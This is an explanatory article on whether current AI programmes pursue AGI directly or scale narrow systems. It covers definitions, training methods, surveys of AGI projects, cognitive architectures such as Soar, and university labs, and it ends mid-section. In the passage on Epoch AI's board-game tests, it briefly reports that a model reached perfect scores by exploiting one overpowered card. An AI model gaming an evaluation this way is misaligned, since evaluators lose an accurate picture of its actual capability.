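# Are current AI research programmes pursuing artificial general intelligence directly, or scaling narrow systems?

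## What it means to pursue general intelligence directly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the range of cognitive tasks a person can. It is usually contrasted with narrow systems, which are built for one task or domain, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. For years AGI was the concern of a small research community, but some of the largest technology companies now name it as their aim, and a few of their leaders think it has been reached. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there" after his company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, but neither defined AGI.

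Some researchers hold that almost nobody works on AGI directly. They say universities have no groups for it, and the large companies are enlarging systems that remain narrow in the way that matters. Others reply that enlarging a general-purpose model (one trained model that people use for many kinds of task) is the most direct route anyone has found. The disagreement is partly about how intelligence works, but a good part of it is about the words "general", "narrow" and "directly", which people have used in different ways since the 1950s.

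### From AI to AGI and back

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funding for ten people to work for two months. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was programmers' inability to make full use of existing computers, and that limited speed and memory mattered less. The modern case for scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power, rests on nearly the opposite view of the main obstacle.

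Accounts of the field's history differ on whether the proposal had a single aim. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reads the new name as marketing that grouped diverse problems together for a funder and set the group apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), thinks that human-level intelligence was the real goal and that it drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years. The proposal contains evidence for both views. Its conjecture covers all of intelligence, but its topics range from networks of artificial neurons to the efficiency of calculations, and a group could work on any one of them and ignore the rest.

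Over time, most AI groups moved from general-purpose systems to domain-specific problems. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and a long-standing member of the AGI community, dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a web page he still updates. He attributes it partly to the difficulty of the general problem. Brooks adds that early computers had almost no means of sensing or acting, so researchers chose work that needed neither, such as games, algebra and theorem proving. Later they shared a simulated table of wooden blocks on which a program could plan, interpret a scene or follow instructions. Stacking blocks was not the goal, but each sub-problem acquired its own techniques, conferences and journals, until no one could keep up with the whole field.

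Brooks insists that the specialists still ultimately wanted general intelligence, while Wang thinks the field lost any common foundation. These views are compatible, since researchers could hope for general intelligence even as they divided their work in a way that left them without a common foundation.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. His usage did not spread. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin asked friends for a less provocative title than "Real AI", the provisional title of a book they were editing.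 Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, an entrepreneur in the same circle, also adopted the term. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The editors had considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same idea. They disliked it because it made every existing program "weak", which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue, IBM's world-beating chess computer, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang dates it to 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006. An annual conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang writes that many of these researchers saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from problem-specific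 work.

The complaint that nobody pursues general intelligence directly is now made about large language models, but it predates them. It was first made about a field of specialists, each with a separate program. Large language models are general-purpose models trained mainly on text, so they do not fit that description, and Wang observes that many people now treat "AGI" and "language model" as synonyms.

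### Four readings of "general"

Wang lists four meanings that people have given the G in AGI. The crudest is that a system can solve all problems. Wang finds no AGI researcher who has proposed this version, though critics like to attack it. He and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience".

Common definitions of general intelligence, including the one at the start of this section, refer to problems that humans can solve. Language models look like the right path to general intelligence under such definitions. Wang reports the objection that these definitions tie intelligence too closely to human beings and outward behaviour.

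One mathematical tradition defines general intelligence over all computable problems. Its model is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations. AIXI gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more, and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The definition is exact, but no computer can run AIXI.

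Finally, a general system may be one that can *try* to solve any problem it can represent, with whatever knowledge and time it has. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, fits this definition, so he is taking part in the debate he surveys.

How one judges a company's progress depends on which of these readings one uses. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a commercial version of the human-solvable reading, and a company gets closer to it with each kind of work it adds to its model. On Wang's preferred reading, the same company might be making no progress, because a longer list of trained skills is weak evidence of how a system will handle a problem it wasn't trained for. Hanna and Bender conclude, more harshly, that the definitions mainly suit the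 finances of whoever offers them. The charter's wording gives some grounds for that suspicion, but its definition is also one of the few that an economist could check.

### How a general-purpose model is made

Deep Blue won at chess largely by search. Its programmers gave it the rules and a way to score positions, and it examined enormous numbers of possible continuations. Language models use a different family of methods, which Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University calls approximation in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025). Engineers take a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters, and change them until its outputs approximate the training data.

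In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model a huge body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. If it gave the one that does come next a probability *p*, the error is −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to more text. Fitted formulas called scaling laws predict how far the error falls as the model, the data and the computing power grow.

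Predicting the next word is in a sense as specific a task as choosing a chess move, but a model must learn much more to do it well. The best prediction of what follows "37 × 12 =" requires arithmetic, and the best prediction of the next line in a computer program requires some grasp of what the program does. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom the journalist George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity. Musser counters that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, so these faculties are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation.

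A pretrained model continues text, which makes it an awkward assistant, so developers also train it on examples of helpful answers. They then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program rewards those that pass. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the program weights each attempt by how far its reward is from that average. It adjusts the parameters to make the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. Over many problems, the model comes to favour habits that lead to correct answers, such as working in steps and checking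 intermediate results.

This second stage makes it harder to describe companies as merely enlarging a predictor of text. Bennett already classed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a hybrid of approximation and more structured problem solving. But sceptics also have a new argument, because checkable tasks come mostly from areas such as mathematics and programming, so a developer may be training a broad model on a rather small set of skills. Experiments are needed to show whether those skills carry over to other work, an effect known as transfer.

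### Two senses of "narrow"

Deep Blue was narrow in the tasks it performed, since it could only play chess. A system can also be narrow in ability because it does not learn new things as it goes. A language model might draft contracts, translate poetry and debug software, yet have exactly the same parameters for its thousandth user as for its first. It would be broad in the first sense and narrow in the second, so someone who calls it general and someone who calls it narrow may both be right. Much of the dispute about AGI is between people using the word in these different senses.

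How well a system performs is also separate from how general it is. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The strongest sceptical arguments usually concern learning. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. In a related argument on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed say the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, a figure that reflects his priorities more than any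 measurement.

Until recently the experimental evidence favoured this side. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card-based board game. It gave them the rulebook, a card database and up to 30 playthroughs, encouraged them to take notes, and told them that only the last fifth of the games would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about where they started, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert player achieved. The expert's score is one person's recollection of a recent game, but the models' lack of improvement does not depend on it.

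The result did not last. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten playthroughs. GPT-6 Astra's scores are harder to interpret because it got a perfect result in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. *EdgeBench*, by the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, reports a similar trend on a different set of long tasks. It finds that the speed at which agents learn from their surroundings appears to double about every three months across model generations. Bennett's 2025 prediction that scaled-up models will always struggle with novelty now looks much less likely to be right.

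These results do not settle what kind of learning is involved. A model that improves at the board game does so by reading its own notes and its record of earlier play, while its parameters stay the same. The AGI Society describes a case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Remembering the task so far evidently helps a great deal. Sutton and Javed go further and want experience to change the network itself. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably ignore the distinction, but it matters more to someone who thinks notes will prove a poor substitute for learning over months or years.

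### Five tests of directness

"Directly" needs as careful a definition as "general" and "narrow". One can judge whether a programme pursues AGI directly by its stated goal, its organisation, its method, its spending and staff, or how it measures success.

Judging a programme by its stated goal is easy, but anyone can claim to be pursuing AGI. Brooks looked in 2018 at groups that used the AGI label and was unimpressed. One company in Eastern Europe promised AGI within ten years, and its plan amounted to a universal algorithm that would learn everything from its environment and a teacher, an aspiration Brooks traces to Alan Turing in 1948. The test can also be too lenient on people who never use the label. Brooks believes that all AI researchers ultimately wanted general intelligence, and if so, even a specialist in recognising the edges of blocks passes. Wang applies a stricter rule to his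 own list of representative projects, which must be clearly oriented to AGI, still active, and well documented in technical publications. Under this rule he excludes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but includes ChatGPT as the representative of language models, even though he denies that AGI and language models are the same thing.

Organisation concerns who, if anyone, is responsible for the whole system. A department with separate groups for vision, language and planning could meet this criterion, provided that somebody is responsible for connecting their work. Wang describes three strategies within AGI research: building separate functions and then connecting them, designing an overall architecture and then filling in its modules, and extending a single core technique. Separate teams are to be expected under the first strategy.

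A programme pursues general intelligence directly if the system it is building could itself become general should the work succeed. The two sides differ most over method. Wang expects an AGI project to have a theory of intelligence, a formal model of that theory and a working implementation. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, rely more on the scaling hypothesis, which claims that scaling known methods, with modest additions, is enough. Bennett counts scaling as one of the field's broad approaches, alongside the search for the simplest models and the search for the least restrictive ones. He doubts that scaling alone will be enough and expects AGI to come from a fusion of approaches.

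An organisation's spending and staffing show what it gives up for its goal. Brooks made a rough version of this check by counting publications. The AGI journal had printed 47 papers in about ten years, while one of the half a dozen computer vision journals had printed 2,080 articles over a longer period. Those figures predate the present boom, and budgets have since become harder to interpret because the same computers can train a model that a company regards both as a step towards AGI and as next year's product.

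How a research programme measures success helps show what it is pursuing, because people work towards the number they report. There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as the AGI Society points out, but there are many candidates, from conversing with a judge to holding down ordinary jobs. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attempted a broader measure, which divides intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gave GPT-5 a score of 57% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A laboratory could measure its success with such a profile, by how its systems perform on unfamiliar tasks, or just by its revenue.

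Consider an invented company, Pennine AI, with 600 employees and one large model.

| Test | What Pennine does | Does it pursue AGI directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Its charter promises AI that can do any intellectual work a person can | Yes |
| Organisation | Teams serve software, legal and customer-support clients; none is responsible for general intelligence | No |
| Method | It pretrains one model for all these uses, then applies reinforcement learning to code and contracts | Yes, if the scaling hypothesis is right |
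| Spending and staff | 30% of computing power trains the shared model and the rest serves customers; five people study learning during use | Depends on whether the shared model counts |
| Measures of success | The board follows revenue and one programming benchmark | No |

A sceptic who looks at Pennine's teams and board reports will see a software business with an unusually versatile product, while an investor who looks at its charter and model will see an AGI company. Neither is wrong about the facts. If the directors deleted the sentence about AGI from the charter, the verdict based on the charter would change, even though every engineer would carry on with the same work.

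The method test is different because Pennine's own records cannot settle it. It depends on whether training on code and contracts also makes the model better at other tasks, such as planning experiments or understanding a stranger's problem. If it does, the company is on a path to general intelligence even if its managers think only about clients. Otherwise, the path is not a direct one, regardless of the company's charter.

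## Projects that name general intelligence as their aim

The stated goal is the easiest of the five tests to apply to a whole field. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, applied roughly this test in 2017 and 2020, when it tried to list every active AGI project in the world. GCRI has published no later edition, and nobody else appears to have made a comparable count, so the only systematic figures predate ChatGPT.

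### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

In GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Seth Baum identified 45 projects in 30 countries. He drew on eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference papers, earlier technical reviews and web searches. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) identified 72 projects in 37 countries. They kept the earlier survey's sources and added the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and suggestions from readers.

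Most of this apparent growth came from searching in more places. The first survey had already found 33 of the 72 projects, and the new search methods turned up 26 of the other 39. The old methods alone would have found 46. When the team recounted the projects for 2017 using what they had since learned, they got 70.

Fitzgerald and colleagues read what each project had published and classified the projects by institution, size, country and other traits. They counted a project as active if it had posted any visible update in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. They call their count of 72 active projects a lower bound, because they searched mainly in English and could not see private work. But the three-year rule raises the count by including groups that had already disbanded. Some entries also overlap, since Ben Goertzel led two of the projects and the neuroscientist Henry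 Markram had started another two.

Private corporations hosted at least part of 39 projects, and universities hosted at least part of 15. The updated figures for 2017 were 32 and 21. The university total fell mainly because project leaders retired or moved to other work.

Most of the projects had few staff. The survey team classed 30 as small (roughly five full-time people or fewer) and another 23 as small to medium (roughly five to 15). The smallest looked like one person's hobby. Only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two simulate brains, and the team treated a simulated brain as a kind of AGI.

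Public statements were a poor guide to the projects' motives. Only three projects said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 belonged to companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues also kept a separate list of 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little work on it, including a program that plays draughts, several chatbots and a library for handling dates and times. They suspected that some of these developers used the term to attract attention.

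### How the inclusion rule made the number

The survey included a project if it described itself as an AGI project or was trying to build something that counts as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It excluded groups that did only deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which later led to language models) unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to survey individually, and they would have far outnumbered the others.

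The team included OpenAI and DeepMind because both had declared AGI as their aim. It also included the research laboratories of Baidu, Tencent and Uber. It left out Google Brain, a deep-learning group in the same company as DeepMind, because it judged the group's work to be mainly narrow, even though Google Brain had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI research. The team found no AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony or Twitter, although Salesforce's chief scientist reportedly hoped to build AGI.

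The published data are enough to work out how some other rules would have changed the total.

| Change to the rule | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Also accept the projects that claimed AGI but showed little work on it | 111 |
| Also accept Google Brain and the AI groups of the seven other corporations | 80 |
| No change | 72 |
| Leave out the small projects | 42 |
| Keep only the large projects | 4 |
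| Keep only the large projects that do not simulate brains | 2 |

The figure of 80 is a minimum, because a rule that accepted all deep learning, whatever its purpose, would include a great deal of ordinary machine-learning research. The two projects that remain under the strictest rule are DeepMind and OpenAI. Both worked mainly in deep learning, so also removing the exception for declared aims would leave no large engineering projects. The count of 72 therefore can't show whether the big companies were pursuing AGI directly, because the survey team had to take a position on that before counting.

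Wang's list of representative projects, which he last updated in February 2026, is shorter still, with 13 entries. The GCRI team had judged two of them, the university projects MicroPsi and SNePS, inactive six years earlier.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also includes Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research, such as training very large models. That was reasonable in a survey about safety practices, since a model can be dangerous whatever its maker intends, but it means these two companies were included for their methods rather than their stated goals.

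Anthropic is a doubtful case even under the original definition. According to the website Keep the Future Human, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI. He uses "powerful AI" to mean much the same thing, and has not explicitly said that he wants to build it.

Repeating the survey today would give a very different picture of the field's resources. According to Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI* (2025), the term AGI has gone from a fringe idea to a rallying cry for the leading labs, while technology companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and staff. Some of that change reflects new ambitions and some only new vocabulary, and it would be hard to separate them by surveying public statements.

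### The argument that only a tiny number work on AGI

Some AGI researchers think all these counts are far too high. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue that tens of thousands of people work in AI but "only a tiny number" work directly on AGI, though they give no figure. They count work as direct only if it is a clearly identified step in, or aspect of, an overall detailed plan to achieve AGI. They think very little research meets this standard, and that generative AI research does not. Voss has a stake in the argument, since he works at the company Aigo.ai and the paper recommends the pair's own architecture as the more direct path.

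The criterion rests on a distinction between the programmer's intelligence and the system's. When engineers work out how to solve a problem and write a program that carries out their solution, they have supplied the intelligence. Voss and Jovanović want systems that acquire knowledge and skills for themselves, continuously and from few examples, and adapt when circumstances change.

They also describe a "Narrow AI Trap", in which a project can drift away from that aim. For example, a team building a general learner might promise its investors a demonstration on insurance claims, which the learner still handles poorly. The quickest fix would be for the engineers to study the claims and write special rules for the difficult ones. The demonstration would go well, but the system would be no better at learning, and the investors would then want the same for mortgages. Benchmarks add to the pressure,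 because an early general system would do badly on tests that suit specialised ones. Academics also need publications, and companies need impressive results to raise money.

This convincingly describes a real temptation, and testing a system on tasks nobody prepared it for can show whether its team has given in. Requiring a detailed plan is a much less convincing criterion, because it assumes that somebody can know the plan in advance.

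Doug Lenat founded Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down what people know. Its team expected to encode at least a million facts about science, politics, the weather and other subjects, together with rules for reasoning about them. Work on Cyc would easily pass the criterion, but a detailed plan can still be wrong, so passing would not show whether hand-written knowledge leads to general intelligence.

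Work can also contribute to AGI without anyone having planned it that way. Voss and Jovanović suggest that carefully checked answers from language models could help to train an AGI by supplying the massive amount of general knowledge it will need. If they are right, researchers who don't meet the criterion have already built something that a successful project would use.

Scaling is the hardest case for Voss and Jovanović. The frontier labs train a larger model, find out what it still cannot do, and change the training. That is a plan of sorts, and each new model is an identifiable step in it. Voss and Jovanović would reply that the plan contains no theory of how a mind works. But they would then be disqualifying the labs for lacking such a theory, and the two sides disagree about whether AGI requires one.

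They also dismissed language models on the grounds that pretrained systems could not learn in real time. This objection has weakened since 2023, because newer models have improved with practice at an unfamiliar board game, although they did so by keeping notes.

Still, a team with no plan can call anything a step towards AGI. A milder criterion would require a team to name the main obstacles between its present system and a general one, and to show that people are working on them. A team could meet it without a complete plan.

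### A small problem in Soar

Voss and Jovanović favour a cognitive architecture, a designed system of memory, reasoning and learning parts meant to reproduce a whole mind. One of the oldest is Soar. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). All Soar agents use the same architecture and differ in the knowledge they contain, Laird explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), so programmers do not rebuild Soar for each new task.

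Suppose an agent has a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap, and must end up with exactly 1 litre in the smaller jug. Soar holds the current situation in its working memory, which *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes as a network of labelled links. One link, labelled "capacity", might join the small jug to the number 3, and another, labelled "contents", might join it to 0. A separate long-term memory holds if–then rules, some of which propose actions, called operators. Both jugs are empty at the start, so the rules propose two operators, one to fill the small jug and one to fill the large jug.

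Other rules can express preferences between operators. Here none of them favours either jug, so the agent cannot choose. This is called an impasse. Soar then opens a substate, where the new problem is to settle the choice. The substate contains a description of why the agent got stuck and a link back to the original situation. Inside it, the agent repeats the same cycle of proposing, choosing and applying operators. If it reaches another impasse, Soar opens a further substate inside the first.

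If the agent has rules for looking ahead, it can try each option on a simulated pair of jugs. It simulates filling the small jug, pouring the water into the large one, filling the small jug again, and pouring until the large jug is full. The large jug has room for only 2 more litres, so 1 litre stays in the small jug. This takes four moves, while starting with the large jug takes at least six. The substate therefore returns a preference for the small jug, Soar removes the substate, and the agent turns on the tap to fill that jug.

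Soar also learns from the episode through a process called chunking, which *Flexibly Instructable Agents* explains. Soar summarises the reasoning that led to the result and stores the summary as a new rule. Here the rule might be to prefer filling the smaller jug when both jugs are empty, their capacities are 3 and 5 litres, and the goal is 1 litre in the smaller. The next time this situation comes up, the rule supplies the answer, so there is no impasse.

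Chunking is a form of continual learning, which means learning during use without a separate round of training. It has been part of Soar for decades, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. But somebody had to write the rules about what happens when one pours water, what counts as success and how to look ahead. The new rule wouldn't help with jugs of 4 and 7 litres, because its conditions include the old capacities. For a job such as reading contracts, a programmer would have to supply a vast amount of knowledge before the agent could learn anything useful from getting stuck. By Voss and Jovanović's own distinction, much of the intelligence in this example belongs to the programmer.

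Language models may now do some of that work. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a language model to turn ordinary-language descriptions into Soar rules, and one of its examples is a water-jug problem.

### Where the older projects stand

Soar's known applications are specific. Its spin-off company, SoarTech, advertises military uses, and the Soar group's list of publications for 2025 includes a system that helps several drones understand a joint mission. The list also includes two papers from that year's AGI conference, one of which applies design patterns from cognitive architectures to agents built on language models. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) also connects cognitive architectures with language agents, mechanism by mechanism. Development of Soar continues on a modest scale. The Soar website offers a recent release, 9.6.3, and a package that links Soar to common robotics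 software. The 45th Soar Workshop, in May 2025, was a one-day meeting at the University of Michigan.

John Anderson's ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human thought in the form of a program. A few small stores, called buffers, hold what the system is currently attending to. When several rules match the buffers' contents, ACT-R picks the one with the highest estimated utility. The time it takes to recall a fact depends on how active that fact is in its memory. Psychologists can therefore compare the program's speed and accuracy with those of people doing the same task.

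The project's long-term ambition, as Wang quotes it, is a system that can perform "the full range of human cognitive tasks", but its day-to-day work is narrower. At the MathPsych conference in July 2026, researchers presented an ACT-R model of how people learn categories. The model followed human learning curves well on one task but was, on average, 9.6 percentage points less accurate than people on another. The size and cause of that gap are useful findings for psychologists, but they do not directly bring a general-purpose machine closer.

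Wang designed his own system, NARS, on the assumption that it would never have enough knowledge or time. It learns from experience and has to divide limited resources among unlimited demands. Wang is building it in four stages, each adding a more expressive language and more rules of inference. In early 2026 he still considered the project very active. Its main products so far are the logic and working programs that use it, which clearly lack human breadth.

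OpenCog is the most openly ambitious of the four. Its designers proposed that their design, once fully implemented and tested on a reasonably large network of computers, would produce general intelligence at the human level and then beyond. They began with simple characters in virtual worlds and a small humanoid robot. The current version, OpenCog Hyperon, is a rewrite intended to improve speed and scale. It combines a shared memory for knowledge with one part that reasons about uncertain facts and another that evolves programs by trial and selection. An informal online list, *AGI Projects Survey* (2025), described Hyperon in July 2025 as under active development, with pilot modules in testing. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the full system did not yet exist and so the team had not been able to test their hypothesis.

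### Few results and little money

The usual criticism of this community is that it has produced many designs but few general results. Kumpulainen and Terziyan (2022) give it some support in *Artificial General Intelligence vs. Industry 4.0*. They searched three journals and two conference series over the five years to 2019 and found 92 papers on AGI. Almost 86% came from the annual AGI conference, which belongs to a small community coordinated by the AGI Society. The much larger International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence published 3,923 papers in the same period, only four about AGI.

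Cognitive architectures were the most common subject, with OpenCog appearing in eight papers. Most of the 92 papers proposed new approaches, often with a prototype or a small experiment, but hardly any examined how well a system worked in practical use. Kumpulainen and Terziyan take this as a sign that the field is very young, which is a generous reading given that Soar, a cognitive architecture, dates from 1982. However, their search undercounts the work because it relied on phrases such as "human-level AI" and would have missed a paper on Soar or ACT-R that used none of them.

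Defenders of cognitive architectures answer that the field has never had enough money. Voss and Jovanović write that no cognitive architecture has shown enough commercial promise to attract substantial funding, and that AGI may not exist yet because no project has combined the right theory with an adequate budget.

The architectures have had some public money, mostly from the American military. In *The Soar User's Manual* (2023), Laird and colleagues write that two defence research contracts from the 1990s supported early versions of the manual. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also sponsored work at the University of Michigan on how Soar learns, which ended with a final technical report in 2005. Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections in nine of the 72 projects they surveyed, including Soar and ACT-R, and most of these connections were grants for basic research. None of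 the architectures was among the four large projects in the survey, and none has had a budget close to that of a frontier lab.

It is unclear whether more money would have helped. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) observes that researchers on projects such as Soar, ACT-R, NARS and OpenCog's earlier design have a large design burden, because they must devise, build and evaluate the combination of mechanisms themselves. A company that trains neural networks can spend extra money on a larger training run almost at once. Soar's developers would have to spend much of a larger budget on people to write more knowledge and more parts, and then make the parts work together. Voss and Jovanović partly concede the point when they say that existing architectures are too modular and inefficient and lack a deep theory of learning, since funding alone would not correct those faults.

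Investors also had a reason to prefer neural networks, because larger ones kept giving better results and developers could partly predict the improvement. Cognitive architectures might have done better with a frontier lab's budget than their record suggests, but their supporters have never had a comparably simple way to show what another hundred million dollars would achieve.

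## University laboratories

Only 15 of the 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey were based at least partly at universities. In *PhD locations for AGI*, Rodriguez-Labra (2021) asked OpenCog's mailing list where he could do a doctorate on the subject. Ben Goertzel replied that he knew of no academic department with a strong AGI programme, only isolated professors. He named Pei Wang at Temple University, Paul Rosenbloom at the University of Southern California, Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland, Kristinn Thórisson in Iceland and Claes Strannegård in Sweden, and said the list was incomplete.

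Goertzel had been organising AGI researchers for well over a decade, so he would probably have known of a department that used that name. He was less well placed to judge groups working on the same problems under other names.

### Laboratories divided by field

The best-known American laboratories divide AI by technical field, and general intelligence is not one of the fields.

| University | How it divides AI research | Work closest to general intelligence |
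|---|---|---|
| MIT | Professors' groups in one large computing laboratory, covering robotics, vision, language and machine learning | Center for Brains, Minds and Machines; Quest for Intelligence |
| Stanford | Professors' groups in the Stanford AI Laboratory, in similar fields | Center for Research on Foundation Models |
| Berkeley | One AI laboratory that spans vision, language, machine learning, planning, control and robotics | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
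| Carnegie Mellon | Separate departments for machine learning, robotics and language technologies | ACT-R, the psychologists' cognitive architecture |
| Alberta (Canada) | Professors' groups, with unusual strength in reinforcement learning | The reinforcement learning group itself |

At the four American universities, professors largely choose their own problems. Nobody has the job of combining the results into one general system, so the universities' main laboratories fail the organisation test. Some of the smaller centres are harder to classify. Stanford set up its centre in 2021, and "foundation model" is the centre's term for a general-purpose model. Much of its best-known work compares models that companies have trained. Stuart Russell founded the Berkeley centre in 2016 to study how people can keep control of very capable AI. Both centres study general systems, but neither aims to build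 one.

MIT comes closer to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly, though its work aims more at a general theory of intelligence than at a generally intelligent machine. It founded the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines in 2013 with money from the US National Science Foundation, and launched the university-wide Quest for Intelligence in 2018. Both treat intelligence as a single subject and bring together people who study brains, children and machines. They hope to explain how minds work well enough to build similar abilities into computers. Joshua Tenenbaum, for example, has modelled how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, on the theory that they run a rough physical simulation in their heads. A good model of this kind is a success for psychology even if no robot ever uses it.

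At Alberta, Rich Sutton and his colleagues study reinforcement learning, which Sutton regards as central to every kind of intelligence. Their programme looks narrower than MIT's because it concerns one family of methods, and it fits Wang's strategy of extending a single core technique. A student in the group might see a paper on how fast an agent should adjust its estimates as a step towards AGI, even though an outsider would think it concerned a statistical detail.

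### Relevant work under other names

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Among those who answered its questions on reasoning, 47% called research on human-level reasoning essential and 42% called it valuable. For research on reasoning in particular domains, the figures were 43% and 50% respectively. Evidently most of these respondents saw no need to choose between human-level and domain-specific reasoning.

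Another example is the report's chapter on embodied AI, which covers systems that have a body and act in real surroundings. In it, the panel members come close to stating the AGI problem. They write that nobody can yet build such an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks. They see no intrinsic obstacle to reaching human level or going beyond it.

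Not all such research should be counted as work on AGI. Suppose a robotics group finds a way to teach a mechanical arm new movements without making it forget the old ones. If the method depends on the geometry of that arm, it contributes to robotics. But if it also lets a language model learn a new language without forgetting arithmetic, it removes one of the main obstacles to a general system. The group's name and the paper's title would be the same either way, and often nobody knows whether the method works more generally until somebody tries it elsewhere.

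Goertzel gave an example of this ambiguity. His son's doctoral supervisor, Josef Urban, is an AGI enthusiast who researches using machine learning to prove theorems. In 2021 Goertzel classed this research as related but narrower work. Frontier labs have since made mathematics with checkable answers a standard part of training general-purpose models, so Urban's subject now looks less peripheral.

### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

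The clearest exception to the claim about universities is in China. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher with a doctorate from Harvard, was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), until 2020. That September he joined Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he became the founding director of the separate Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He had spent nearly half his life in the United States, and *‘I have to do it’* (Thao and Ngo, 2025) reports that he returned to China in search of stronger support.

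*Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the institute as state-backed and as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission. In statements to state bodies, Zhu has compared the project to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

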